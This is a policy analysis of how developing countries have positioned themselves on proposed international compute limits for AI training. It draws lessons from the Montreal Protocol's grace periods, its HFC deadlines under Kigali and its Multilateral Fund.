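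Xinhua's summary of the four briefings mentions no ceiling on the size of a training run, though licensing could easily include a compute threshold and Amodei's verification system could serve a treaty that had one. Delangue thought the biggest danger was an "asymmetry of powerful AI", including one between a few countries and the rest of the world, and he recommended open-source tools as a remedy. A late developer could quote him against a freeze, and perhaps against any limit that left the strongest closed models in use.

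Among the governments, France came closest to endorsing restraint on development. According to the Chinese-language report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot said AI development must keep pace with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He wanted states to write common rules within the UN. Compute limits, licensing and mandatory tests would each be a way to apply his principle about pace, and the report does not mention Barrot choosing between them.

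Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to put control of AI at the centre of the G20 when Britain leads it in 2027. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) says he was seeking a single set of global standards. Britain's position had been milder a year earlier. In a Security Council debate in September 2025, the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, named "resilience" as the only way forward (United Nations, *10005th Meeting (PM)*).

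The American position hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* records that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the 2025 debate that the United States totally rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. In 2026 Kratsios accepted that countries would talk about AI but said the talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said worries about control were no reason to pause, and he told allies and partners that the United States wanted them to share in the technology's benefits.

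China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for equal attention to development and security. Fu said every country should be free to choose its AI technology, warned against making others take sides, and criticised unnamed powers that seek "digital hegemony". Fu, too, recommended open-source models. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own controls and any international dialogue to be inclusive, based on consensus and between governments. A binding compute limit enforced by foreign inspectors would be hard to reconcile with Russia's position.

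These statements matter for late developers because the most detailed draft treaty needs both incumbents to run it. In September 2026, one of them publicly rejected a pause, and the other was promoting the spread of open models. The two countries reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation. But a government such as Kenya's or Brazil's had no joint offer to consider, and little reason to spend political capital taking a position on one.

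### What developing countries told the Council

The Democratic Republic of Congo argued most clearly for giving developing countries a voice. Its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said they could not be reduced to "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". Dunya News reports that she also objected to these countries receiving standards they had too small a part in writing, and warned against repeating the economic imbalances of past decades.

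The complaint fits some of the drafts fairly well, though Wagner was not discussing compute limits. A Congolese official could fairly say that the training ceiling and two-member council Scher and colleagues propose would make the country a user of someone else's technology under someone else's rules. The country has no programme that the ceiling would stop, so its immediate loss would be small. Its objection would be about its status and future, and money or extra chips might not settle it.

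Pakistan made all three requests. Its deputy prime minister and foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, addressed the same meeting, as Radio Pakistan's *DPM reaffirms Pakistan’s commitment to international cooperation on AI* (2026) confirms. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that he called for human control over AI and listed misinformation and cyber-attacks among the risks. He also warned against shutting countries out of the technology, welcomed the first UN dialogue on AI governance and backed a Chinese-led initiative for cooperation.

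Pakistan mainly wants restraint in military uses of AI. Dar said that emerging technology must not become another part of the arms race, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026). Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026) reports that at a later Council meeting in November, Pakistan insisted that decisions about nuclear weapons stay strictly under human control and said that today's wars were becoming proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting. A state could agree to all of this and still train models of any size. Military targeting systems can also be small enough to fall below every compute limit proposed so far.

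Liberia's ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, sounded the most urgent, warning that week that hesitation today could lead to catastrophe tomorrow. ABC News quotes no proposal with the remark, which suggests only that concern about severe risk extends beyond countries with frontier companies.

The Council's record is incomplete because none of the four states that a low ceiling would soon affect (India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) held a seat in 2026. The members that spoke for the developing world were mostly countries that a limit on training would not affect for a long time. Britain's plan to use the G20 might produce better evidence, since India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia are members.

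### In the General Assembly

The General Assembly, where every member state may speak, held its annual debate in the same weeks. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements, whereas five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. The UN named control, accountability and equitable access as the main themes.

The count measures attention to AI, so a president who wants more data centres and a president who wants a pause each add one to it. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the debate, summed up the issue by asking who designs the technology, who benefits, who bears the risks, and who answers for the harm. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, compared AI with climate change and said developing countries should have an equal voice on both. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, asked for human control over machines before AI begins deciding what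 happens on the battlefield, which is again a restraint on how AI is used.

Economic forecasts help explain why access ranks so high. Dunya News cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add about 4 per cent to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years under the right conditions. The World Bank has said AI could deliver a century's worth of development in a decade if countries closed their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills.

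A finance minister who believes either forecast will be wary of any proposal that sounds like it would slow progress. Yet the conditions the World Bank names are power lines, internet connections and trained people, none of which requires a country to train a frontier model. A limit that left existing models available could therefore preserve much of the forecast gain, unless it also capped fine-tuning tightly. Supporters of such a limit would do well to make this point.

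### Summits and new organisations

The BRICS group gives better evidence about the larger late developers than the Council does, because its members include India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, along with China and Russia. In a statement on AI governance issued in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, its leaders put the UN at the centre of rule-making and defended each country's right to develop AI and regulate it at home. They also asked for fair access, open-source cooperation and help with skills. They acknowledged that AI carries risks but proposed no limit on training. Their emphasis on national regulation would be hard to reconcile with letting inspectors refuse permission for a training run.

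Joint statements like this one have to be acceptable to every signatory. China, an incumbent, helped shape the text, and its interest in spreading Chinese models overlaps with other countries' wish to receive them. The statement shows what India and Brazil could agree to alongside China, but not how either would respond to an actual compute limit if they were offered something in return.

India had more freedom to set the agenda as host of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The series began in Britain in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit, and the new name reflects a shift in interest. India organised the work around seven themes. One was "safe and trusted AI", and another was the democratisation of AI resources, meaning wider access to compute, data and models. Most of the others concerned what AI could do for people, from skills to science. India wanted to discuss using AI more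 than slowing it down.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026, offers every member state a seat. It meets the demand for a voice better than any other forum, so it is easy to see why Pakistan welcomed it. The General Assembly's terms for the Dialogue cover capacity gaps, human rights, open models, and safe and trustworthy systems, but exclude military AI. Delegates could bring up limits on training as a safety issue, but the Dialogue is a forum for discussion and can't bind states to them.

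In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, announced plans for a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and presented it as a way to share AI more widely with developing countries. It could give late developers access to AI and perhaps some influence. It would also give them an alternative if they disliked a US-led treaty, so they would probably not support a compute limit unless China did.

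### What the public thinks

Two large surveys from 2025 cover attitudes relevant to compute limits. Pollsters have not asked people in developing countries whether they would accept a limit set in FLOP, and few people anywhere could give a considered answer.

Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About three in five respondents in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with two in five in advanced economies. Across the whole sample, 70 per cent thought regulation was necessary. The greater trust in emerging economies suggests that appeals to fear would persuade fewer people there, although people can like AI and still want it regulated.

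The Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In India, 89 per cent trusted their own country. In the median country, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China. If India joined a treaty that began with an American and Chinese council, its government would have to explain to voters why it had handed part of the job to two powers that most people elsewhere do not trust with it.

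Pew also found that attitudes to AI vary a good deal between developing countries. In Brazil, 48 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, nearly the same as in the United States. Brazil's government might therefore find it easier to win public support for a limit than its place among the ambitious late developers would suggest. But Pew measured concern about every use of AI in daily life, and people worried about their jobs or fake videos may see no connection with the size of a training run.

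### How the positions differ

India's government has put adoption and access first, and it is funding Indian foundation models. The Indian public trusts it to regulate AI, and some Indian commentators would consider a pause if it did not lock in the present order. India might therefore join a carefully designed agreement, but it is unlikely to join a plain freeze.

The Gulf states are buying chips in bulk to become computing hubs, so a limit on the speed of clusters would hurt them more than a ceiling on training runs. *A Narrow Path* proposes a speed limit that a single cluster of 35,000 GB300s would exceed many times over. A high ceiling on training runs would leave most of a hub's business unaffected, since a hub can earn its money by running models for customers. The Gulf states have also bargained successfully with Washington recently, so they have something to lose by angering it. If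 the United States ever supported a limit, that dependence could push them to join.

Pakistan might care more about its position relative to India than about its own training plans. A ceiling low enough to restrict India's programme would restrict India before Pakistan, and a government worried about an arms race might see some advantage in that. Dar's reported remarks do not make this argument, but they suggest that Pakistan would judge a limit partly as a security measure and would want military AI covered as well.

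The Democratic Republic of Congo and countries in a similar position have the least to give up now, so their agreement would be easy to obtain if present losses were all that mattered. But Wagner's speech was about who designs the technology and who writes the standards. A treaty drafted without these countries, then offered for signature with an aid package, would repeat the experience the minister was complaining about.

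## Later deadlines for developing countries: the ozone grace period

China and India turned down the Montreal Protocol in the late 1980s and joined only after its members changed the terms. The treaty protects the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise harm living things. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy ozone for decades after their release. In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed on the protocol, which committed its members to halve their use of CFCs in stages and freeze their use of halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers.

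### How Article 5 worked

Article 5 of the treaty gave developing countries a grace period of extra years before the common rule bound them. Diplomats call the countries entitled to it Article 5 countries. The original terms are on the *Article 5* page published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which runs the treaty's secretariat.

A developing country qualified if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year. It could meet this test when it joined or at any later point in the treaty's first ten years. A country's use was its production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys. A kilogram of either of the two most common CFCs counted as one kilogram, while a kilogram of the most damaging halon counted as ten.

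A country that qualified could delay each of its cuts by ten years. In the meantime, it could increase its use of the chemicals to meet its "basic domestic needs", but only up to 0.3 kilograms per person.

After the ten years, the country had to start cutting from a baseline of its average use in 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower.

A hypothetical country of 50 million people that used 5,000 tonnes a year in 1987, or 0.1 kilograms per person, could triple its use to 15,000 tonnes without breaking the rules. If it averaged 10,000 tonnes from 1995 to 1997, halving that would return it to its 1987 level of 5,000 tonnes. A country of the same size that had stayed at 5,000 tonnes throughout would have to cut its use to 2,500. The baseline therefore rewarded countries for increasing their use until 1997, although the ceiling limited the reward.

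Because the test was a numerical limit, a country could also move into the category. Singapore used 4,823 tonnes in 1986, according to UNEP's *Report of the Secretariat on the Reporting of Data by the Parties* (1991). That was about 1.8 kilograms per person, far too much to qualify. By 1989 it had cut its use to 846 tonnes, and by 2001 it was an Article 5 country.

### What the ceiling allowed China and India

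India had about 800 million people at the time and China about 1.1 billion, so a small allowance per person added up to a very large national one.

| | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| India's ceiling (0.3 kg × 800 million people) | 240,000 |
| China's ceiling (0.3 kg × 1.1 billion people) | 330,000 |
| Both ceilings together | 570,000 |
| Actual use in both countries in 1986 | at most 75,000 |
| World use in 1986 | 1,172,000 |

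The figure for actual use is an upper bound because the data were poor. India had sent UNEP incomplete figures, and the secretariat used its own estimate for China. But all the developing countries still outside the treaty in May 1991, including China and India, had used a total of only 74,943 tonnes in 1986. The comparison with the ceilings is approximate because the ceilings are in weighted tonnes and the 1986 totals are in unweighted tonnes.

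China and India could therefore have increased their use more than sevenfold. At their ceilings, they would have added about 495,000 tonnes a year to world use. Developed countries used about 1.03 million tonnes, so halving that would have saved at most 515,000. The two countries could have offset nearly all of the treaty's benefit while complying with it, though outside the treaty they would have had no ceiling.

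Neither China nor India was likely to reach its ceiling soon, but both were building up their industries. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010), a study of why the two countries joined, reports that China had 12 CFC factories by 1989 and India had four. It also cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double CFC production from its 1986 level even if all four kept to the rules.

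The Montreal Protocol could start without China and India. It came into force on 1 January 1989 with 29 countries and the European Economic Community as members, which together accounted for 83 per cent of world use, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Director of the United Nations Environment Programme* (1989). China and India were responsible for less than 7 per cent of the problem in 1986, but they had bargaining power because they might use much more later, and nobody could solve the problem over the following decades without them.

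When the Montreal Protocol's members met in London in June 1990, UNEP's head, Mostafa Tolba, told them that two of the newly industrialising nations still outside the treaty had over a third of the world's people. He said there could be no meaningful treaty without full agreement on incentives for such nations (UNEP, *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, 1990).

### Why they refused the first offer

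Several developing countries complained in London about how the treaty was working. The minutes do not name the speakers, so we cannot tell whether India or China was among them. One delegate said that the CFC quota on national industries had forced their country to turn investors away. The same delegate objected that developing countries had to keep their use 70 per cent below the level of developed ones.

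The 70 per cent figure is about right for 1986. The European Economic Community used roughly one kilogram per person that year and the United States about 1.4, against a ceiling of 0.3 for Article 5 countries. The planned cuts would have narrowed the gap, but even after halving its use, the United States would still have had more than twice as much per person as the ceiling allowed India.

Another delegate spoke for a developing country outside the treaty that "fell awkwardly" between the rules for rich and poor countries because of its per-person use of ozone-depleting chemicals. That use was apparently too high to qualify for the delay, so joining would have put the country on the same schedule as the United States. Any single threshold creates cases like this. The delegate asked the members to make room for such countries as soon as possible.

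According to Pfluger, Indian officials objected that the countries that had caused the damage should repair it. Developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people and used 88 per cent of the CFCs. India also feared having to buy substitutes it could not make itself, which some Indians called green imperialism. Two-thirds of India's CFC users were small or informal businesses scattered across the country, and the government did not know how to find them all.

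China's environmental agency acknowledged that ozone loss would hurt the Chinese more than anyone, since they were a fifth of humanity, but said the country would go on making the chemicals because the call for modernisation was "so irresistible". Both governments wanted rich countries to pay the extra cost of switching away from them.

When the members rewrote the treaty in London, they created a fund to pay those costs, strengthened the promises on technology, and changed the voting rule. Under the 1987 text, a contested vote to tighten the cuts needed the support of members that accounted for at least half of all use, which gave the heaviest users a veto. The new rule required separate majorities of developed and developing members.

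India's delegate said the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the new one met many of their concerns. China's delegate spoke of useful progress, and both promised to recommend the treaty at home. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. Pfluger says both joined in June 1990, but UNEP still listed them as non-members in May 1991.

China and India accepted a stricter treaty than the one they had refused. In 1987 the members had agreed to halve their CFC use, but in London they agreed to end it. The grace period was still ten years, and the ceiling was still 0.3 kilograms. The delay probably made joining easier, but it cannot explain why the two countries changed their minds, since they had already refused a treaty that offered it. The money, the promises on technology and the threat of losing trade with members are better explanations.

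### What happened by 2010

The current version of UNEP's *Article 5* ties the delay to the timetable that the members agreed in London.

| Step for CFCs | Developed countries, London timetable | Article 5 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at the baseline | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| Cut by 50 per cent | 1995 | 2005 |
| Cut by 85 per cent | 1997 | 2007 |
| End of use, apart from agreed exceptions | 2000 | 2010 |

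Developed countries later brought their end date forward to 1996. Article 5 countries kept theirs, so in practice the delay grew from ten years to fourteen.

According to UNEP's *Report of the Secretariat on Information Provided by the Parties* (2001), Article 5 countries used 24 per cent less CFC than their baseline in 1999, the year of the freeze, and produced 10 per cent less. But they had first used the grace period to grow, and their CFC production in 1999 was still 119 per cent higher than in 1986. World production nonetheless fell by 87 per cent over the same period, because developed countries had almost stopped producing CFCs.

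China and India never came close to their ceilings. In the baseline years of 1995 to 1997, China used about 58,000 tonnes of CFCs a year and India less than 7,000. Both ended most of their remaining CFC production before the 2010 deadline, China in 2007 and India in 2008. By 2010, developing countries as a group had ended nearly all CFC use, with exceptions such as asthma inhalers.

Many factories replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do much less damage to ozone but still do some. Between 1989 and 1999, HCFC use more than quadrupled in the Article 5 countries that reported data for both years. The members therefore had to write a second grace period, under which developing countries froze their HCFC use in 2013 and must end almost all of it by 2030.

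The weakest part of the system was data reporting. Maldives and Uganda told the secretariat that they lacked the experts to collect the data. As late as August 2001, UNEP could not calculate a baseline for 12 Article 5 countries because they had not reported their use. These were mostly small or war-damaged states, such as Vanuatu and Angola, so the gaps made little difference to the ozone layer. To deal with the gaps, the members allowed a country without data only temporary Article 5 status, which it could lose if it kept failing to report.

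### Cheating after the deadline

The most serious known breach came after the grace period had ended. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, a gas manufacturers had used to make insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012. Governments were reporting almost no production at the time.

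The following year, scientists used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Campaigners had already found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal substitutes. The Chinese government inspected foam makers, shut down illegal producers and prosecuted some of them. By 2019, global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

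The extra emissions were small by historical standards, less than 4 per cent of the CFC-11 that treaty members reported using in 1986. They came from businesses breaking Chinese law, and nothing suggests that the government had decided to abandon the treaty, so the episode doesn't show that a ten-year delay was a mistake. But an end date needs enforcement long after it has passed, and self-reported figures would not have revealed the problem. Scientists detected it because the gas drifts across borders, where other countries can measure it without sending in inspectors.

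### Two grace periods at Kigali

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which barely harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, then replaced HCFCs. In October 2016 the members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut HFCs too. For the first time, they split developing countries into two groups with different deadlines. The dates below for developed countries come from a summary by the Indian energy-policy group Shakti Foundation.

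| | Most developed countries | Most developing countries, including China and Brazil | India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years that set the HFC baseline | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Freeze | none | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut, of 10 per cent | 2019 | 2029 | 2032 |
| Final cut | 85 per cent by 2036 | 80 per cent by 2045 | 85 per cent by 2047 |

The baseline years matter as much as the freeze. If a country's HFC use grows by 10 per cent a year, roughly what the Indian industry expected of its home market, setting the baseline four years later makes the HFC part of it 46 per cent larger. Every later cut is then measured from that higher level. For both groups, the baseline also includes a fixed amount based on past HCFC use, which reduces the difference.

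Developing countries had asked for very different freeze dates. UNEP's *Updated consolidation of the amendment proposals submitted by parties* (2016) lists their proposals from that July. India wanted a freeze in 2031, and China wanted one in 2025 or 2026. African countries, the Pacific islands and much of Latin America asked for 2021, earlier than either group eventually got. Poorer countries did not always want more time than richer ones. The Gulf states, which are much richer than most of Africa, asked for 2028, and India's group eventually got exactly the dates the Gulf states had proposed.

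China and India had negotiated side by side on the ozone treaty for decades, and together they produced most of the world's HFCs. *Growing Apart* (Yang, 2023) attributes their split to where their companies sold their goods and how their governments made decisions.

China was the world's largest exporter of air conditioners and refrigerators. Its customers in Europe and America were already turning away from HFCs, so Chinese manufacturers had to stop using them regardless of the treaty's terms. Some formed partnerships with foreign chemical companies that held the patents on substitutes. Others converted production lines to propane, which is cheap and needs no patent licence but is flammable. Even so, according to Chinese industry reports, the industries that produced or used most of China's HFCs wanted the freeze to start between 2027 and 2029, or at least after 2024. The government agreed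 to 2024.

Indian companies sold mainly at home, where most families did not yet own an air conditioner. The country's largest HFC producer had tripled its capacity in 2014 and wanted time to recover its investment. Cooling equipment makers urged the government to delay the change for as long as possible, while some research groups pushed for a faster one. The government consulted both sides and chose a 2028 freeze, which fell between their positions. That date had a commercial advantage because patents on the main substitute for car air conditioners were due to start expiring around 2025.

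Yang interviewed negotiators and attended the talks from 2017 to 2019, after the Kigali deal, so the account relies partly on participants' memories. It also compares only two countries, too few to separate the effect of export markets from that of political systems. The trade explanation is more convincing because China had been authoritarian throughout the earlier decades, when it and India took the same position. American pressure also played a part. China agreed to negotiate on HFCs after talks with the United States in 2013, and Indian officials then worried about missing out on markets, technology and aid.

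India also ended up in a separate group from China, as it had wanted for years. Indian participants had argued that China was too developed to deserve the same concessions as other developing countries. In 1987 a single test had covered developing countries from Kenya to China. At Kigali, countries could in effect choose their group, which avoided an argument over who was rich enough to move faster.

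### Where Kigali stands in 2026

The Kigali Amendment has been in force since 2019, and more than 160 countries have joined it. China and India both ratified it in 2021. China and the rest of its group are in the third year of their freeze but do not have to cut anything until 2029. It is too early to call this second grace period a success, because holding use at a recent level is much easier than reducing it.

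India's group is in the last of the three years that set its baseline. Each extra tonne of HFCs that an Indian company uses in 2026 adds a third of a tonne to the country's baseline, so the schedule rewards high use until the end of December. The ozone treaty had the same flaw in the 1990s, but it included a per-person ceiling, whereas Kigali's HFC rules set no fixed upper limit on the baseline.

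### Conditions for a delay that ends

The 0.3-kilogram ceiling let other members calculate the worst case before agreeing to the delay. It did not keep developing countries' use low, since the largest of them stayed far below it. The worst case was bad, and one group of observers in London protested that the plan would let pollution rise by 50 per cent before CFC use ended. But governments could weigh a known maximum against the risk of having China and India outside the treaty with no maximum.

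The end date gave businesses a reason to stop investing in CFCs well before the deadline. A company considering a new CFC plant in 1995 knew that it could sell to the home market for at most 15 years. If each government had been able to negotiate its own extension, the company might have built the plant and lobbied for more time. When the members carried out their promised review of developing countries' position, due by 1995, they kept the ten-year delay for CFCs.

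Above all, Article 5 countries had substitutes for CFCs by the time their grace period ended. In London in 1990, the heads of several delegations declared that they were "convinced of the availability" of better chemicals or technologies. Developed countries then stopped using CFCs fourteen years before developing countries had to, which gave manufacturers time to test the replacements and increase production. An Indian refrigerator company could meet the 2010 deadline by switching to these replacements and continue selling refrigerators.

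HFCs are a harder case because no single substitute works everywhere. Yang describes a choice between patented chemicals that fit existing equipment and cheap natural ones that require new designs. Uncertainty about which to use helped divide China and India and made the HFC timetable much slower than the one for CFCs. Developing countries got 11 years from the freeze to the end of CFC use, but they will have at least 19 years from the freeze to the final HFC cut, after which they may still use 15 or 20 per cent of their baseline.

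## Paying for compliance: the ozone fund

The first version of the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries extra time but no money. It asked members to cooperate on technical assistance but did not mention financial help, as Talbot (1992) notes in *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*. In June 1990, the London meeting replaced that vague promise with a requirement that developed countries finance a Multilateral Fund. Under *The London Amendment* (Ozone Secretariat, 1990), the fund would meet "all agreed incremental costs" of Article 5 countries, meaning the extra costs they bear because they comply with the treaty.

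The payments had to come on top of other aid, so a donor could not relabel money it was already giving. A month earlier, the United States had proposed helping through existing organisations and with existing money. European governments wanted a new fund, and the George H. W. Bush administration accepted this on 15 June, twelve days before the London meeting opened.

### What the fund would pay for

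A hypothetical refrigerator factory in India shows how the rules worked. It makes 200,000 refrigerators a year, each containing 0.2 kilograms of CFC, and its owner wants to switch to HFC-134a, a substitute without chlorine. Talbot gives the gas prices as 50 cents a pound for a common CFC in 1987 and a projected $3 a pound for HFC-134a in 1994. All the other figures are invented.

| Item | Cost | Would the fund pay? |
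|---|---|---|
| Converting the existing assembly line | $700,000 | Yes |
| Retraining workers and licensing a new design | $100,000 | Yes |
| More expensive gas during a two-year transition | $440,000 | Yes |
| Savings from wasting less gas | –$40,000 | Deducted from the grant |
| More expensive gas after the transition | $220,000 a year | No |
| A second assembly line to double output | $900,000 | No |

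The grant would be $1.2 million. The second assembly line does not qualify because the factory would build it even without the treaty, to sell more refrigerators. The fund covered higher running costs only for a transition period, and the London meeting did not set its length. After that, the factory or its customers would pay. Although the new gas costs six times as much as the old one, it adds only about $1.10 to the cost of each refrigerator.

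The Indian government would first need a country programme, its national plan for ending CFC use. The World Bank ran the investment side of the fund, so it would probably help prepare the request. Any project costing the fund more than $500,000 then went to an Executive Committee of member governments for approval. Smaller projects did not need the committee's approval, but a government that disagreed with the decision could appeal to the committee.

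The word "agreed" in the treaty left much open to dispute. The committee was supposed to fund the most cost-effective option while taking account of the country's industrial strategy. If a cheaper substitute would have worked, the factory might have received less than $1.2 million. Under the rules, the committee also had to consider how to avoid deindustrialisation and lost export revenue, which gave the Indian side a counterargument.

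### How much money there was

The members gave the fund $160 million for its first three years, 1991 to 1993, and agreed to add up to $80 million as more countries joined. The official text does not name these countries, but Talbot ties the extra money to China and India. According to UNEP's minutes, Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, also linked money to membership when she opened the meeting, promising at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

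Contributions followed the scale that the UN uses for its own budget, with no country paying more than a quarter. The American share was $13.3 million a year before any increase. A few developing countries that did not qualify for Article 5 also had to pay. Singapore owed $69,041 a year and the United Arab Emirates $119,253.

India thought the sums were far too small. Its environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, said that India's allocation of $40 million would cover little of a bill that might reach $600 million. Many developing countries called even the full $240 million insignificant, given that taxes on CFCs were expected to raise $8 billion over five years. Talbot reports that the American contribution would be about two cents of every dollar from the CFC tax.

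According to the Multilateral Fund's own list, its three-year budgets stayed between $450 million and $573 million from 1994 to 2023, then rose to $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The budgets since 1991 add up to $6.2 billion, but actual spending has been lower because they include money left over from earlier periods. IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* (2022) reports that only $475 million of the $540 million budget for 2021 to 2023 was new.

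In November 2026, the members agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029. The Ozone Secretariat says that $360 million of this is new money and $335 million is carried over. The treaty's expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the budget covers roughly 40 to 55 per cent of that. The secretariat calls the support adequate, but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates disagreed. The size of the carry-over suggests that donors are not the only constraint, since the fund has also had trouble spending the money it already has.

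### Equal seats and two majorities

Donors and recipients disagreed about who should control the money. Several developing countries wanted the fund to be directly accountable to the treaty's members. One large donor wanted the World Bank to finance the investments and UN agencies to do most of the rest, with no new bureaucracy. Under the compromise, the World Bank and the UN agencies did the work, and the Executive Committee supervised them.

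Each group of countries chose seven of the committee's 14 members, and the chair alternated between the groups every year. Brazil, Egypt, Ghana, Jordan, Malaysia, Mexico and Venezuela held the first developing-country seats. Talbot writes that the United States got a permanent seat because of the size of its contribution, although the committee's written terms do not mention permanent seats.

The committee had to seek consensus first. If that failed, a decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast and also a majority within each group. With all 14 members voting, two-thirds meant ten votes. The seven donors and three recipients could supply ten, but the decision would still fail because three is not a majority of the seven recipients. Any four members of either group could therefore block a decision. The treaty's full membership used the same rule for decisions about the fund.

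The two-majority rule gave developing countries much more power than recipients of a fund normally have, since donors usually control the money they give. Developing countries could reject a budget as too small, but they could not force donors to approve a larger one.

### Linking compliance to payment

Under Article 5 of the amended treaty, developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial cooperation" and the transfer of technology. A country that had taken all practicable steps but still could not comply, because the money or technology had not arrived, could notify the secretariat in writing. The secretariat would pass the notice to the other members, who had to consider it at their next meeting and decide what to do. Until then, nobody could start the treaty's non-compliance procedure against that country.

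The clause did not release a country from its obligations merely because a payment was late. The members judged each claim by the two-majority vote, so neither donors nor developing countries could decide it alone. The protection also ended with the meeting unless the members extended it, so a deadlock could apparently leave the country unprotected again. Even so, under the clause, a donor's failure to pay became a recognised part of any argument about compliance.

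China used similar language in 1996, when its government said it would meet the treaty's requirements provided that "sufficient funds are made available and needed technologies are transferred". China had some reason to worry, because late contributions had left the fund almost $10 million short for eligible projects in December 1994. According to *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Zhao and Ortolano, 2003), Chinese officials feared that donors would lose interest and stop paying. This was one reason they wanted to end the use of CFCs early, while money was still available.

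### The no-precedent statement

The minutes from London record that "a major potential contributor", which they do not name, accepted the fund but said that nobody should treat it as a precedent for other issues, where conditions might be different. Talbot identifies the United States as the government worried about precedent and gives global warming as the reason. Climate negotiations were about to begin, and the United States did not want to enter them having already accepted a duty to pay.

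President Bush had set three tests for supporting a fund: adequate scientific evidence of what caused the problem, strong evidence that the fund would help to solve it, and reasonable and predictable costs. The amended treaty's preamble repeats these points almost one by one. It describes ozone depletion as "scientifically established" and the necessary funds as "predictable" and expected to make "a substantial difference". A sceptical donor could later argue that climate change met none of these conditions as clearly.

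The treaty says only that the fund is "without prejudice" to future arrangements on other environmental issues. That wording stops anyone from citing the fund as an obligation but still allows them to copy it. By Talbot's account, most delegates, including Americans, privately or publicly accepted that they had set an important precedent anyway. Developing countries have asked for climate finance ever since. A donor asked to pay for a comparable AI fund would probably want a similar disclaimer.

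### Patents and profits

China and India told the London meeting that money would not be enough, because they also needed the technology for making substitutes. Private companies owned most of that technology. DuPont, an American chemical company that had long sold CFCs, was a leader in developing the replacements and wanted governments to accept them as a long-term solution. It would gain from a ban on CFCs if customers then had to buy the replacements.

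Developing countries were concerned about how they would get ozone-safe technology and who would profit from it. One speaker in London warned against letting "a few enterprises" make exorbitant profits out of protecting the environment. Another complained that rich countries had designed laws to stop the transfer of ozone-harming technology but said they could not guarantee the transfer of ozone-safe alternatives. One delegation thought the transfer should be free. DuPont and the Indian chemical company SRF both had observers at the meeting.

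India wanted the treaty to make the transfer of technology mandatory. Industrialised countries regarded this as "environmental blackmail", according to a memoir by the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, quoted in a 2013 opinion article in The Hindu. They refused to waive patents because they thought doing so would undermine international patent and copyright treaties. They also argued that American companies, which had already spent $3 billion on research into substitutes by the US government's count, might not have done so if they had expected to give the results away.

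India's demand failed after China softened its position. Under the final text, each member is to take "every practicable step" to transfer the best substitutes under "fair and most favourable conditions". India had objected to that kind of wording because it guaranteed nothing. A government could encourage DuPont to license its technology without having the power to compel it.

Western companies proposed joint ventures in India, but DuPont's conditions were that it keep control of the technology, control safety standards and receive compensation. India wanted partners that would export substitutes to other developing countries. An Indian company that accepted DuPont's terms could make HFC-134a, but DuPont might decide how it used the process and where it sold the product. An Indian manufacturer that had made its own CFCs would then depend on a foreign competitor.

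The fund could help pay for a licence, because the incremental costs it covered included patents, designs and extra royalties. Taxpayers in rich countries would give money to an Indian company, which would pass some of it to a patent holder in a rich country. This lowered the rule's cost to India without reducing DuPont's profit from it. But the fund could not help if a technology's owner refused to sell it.

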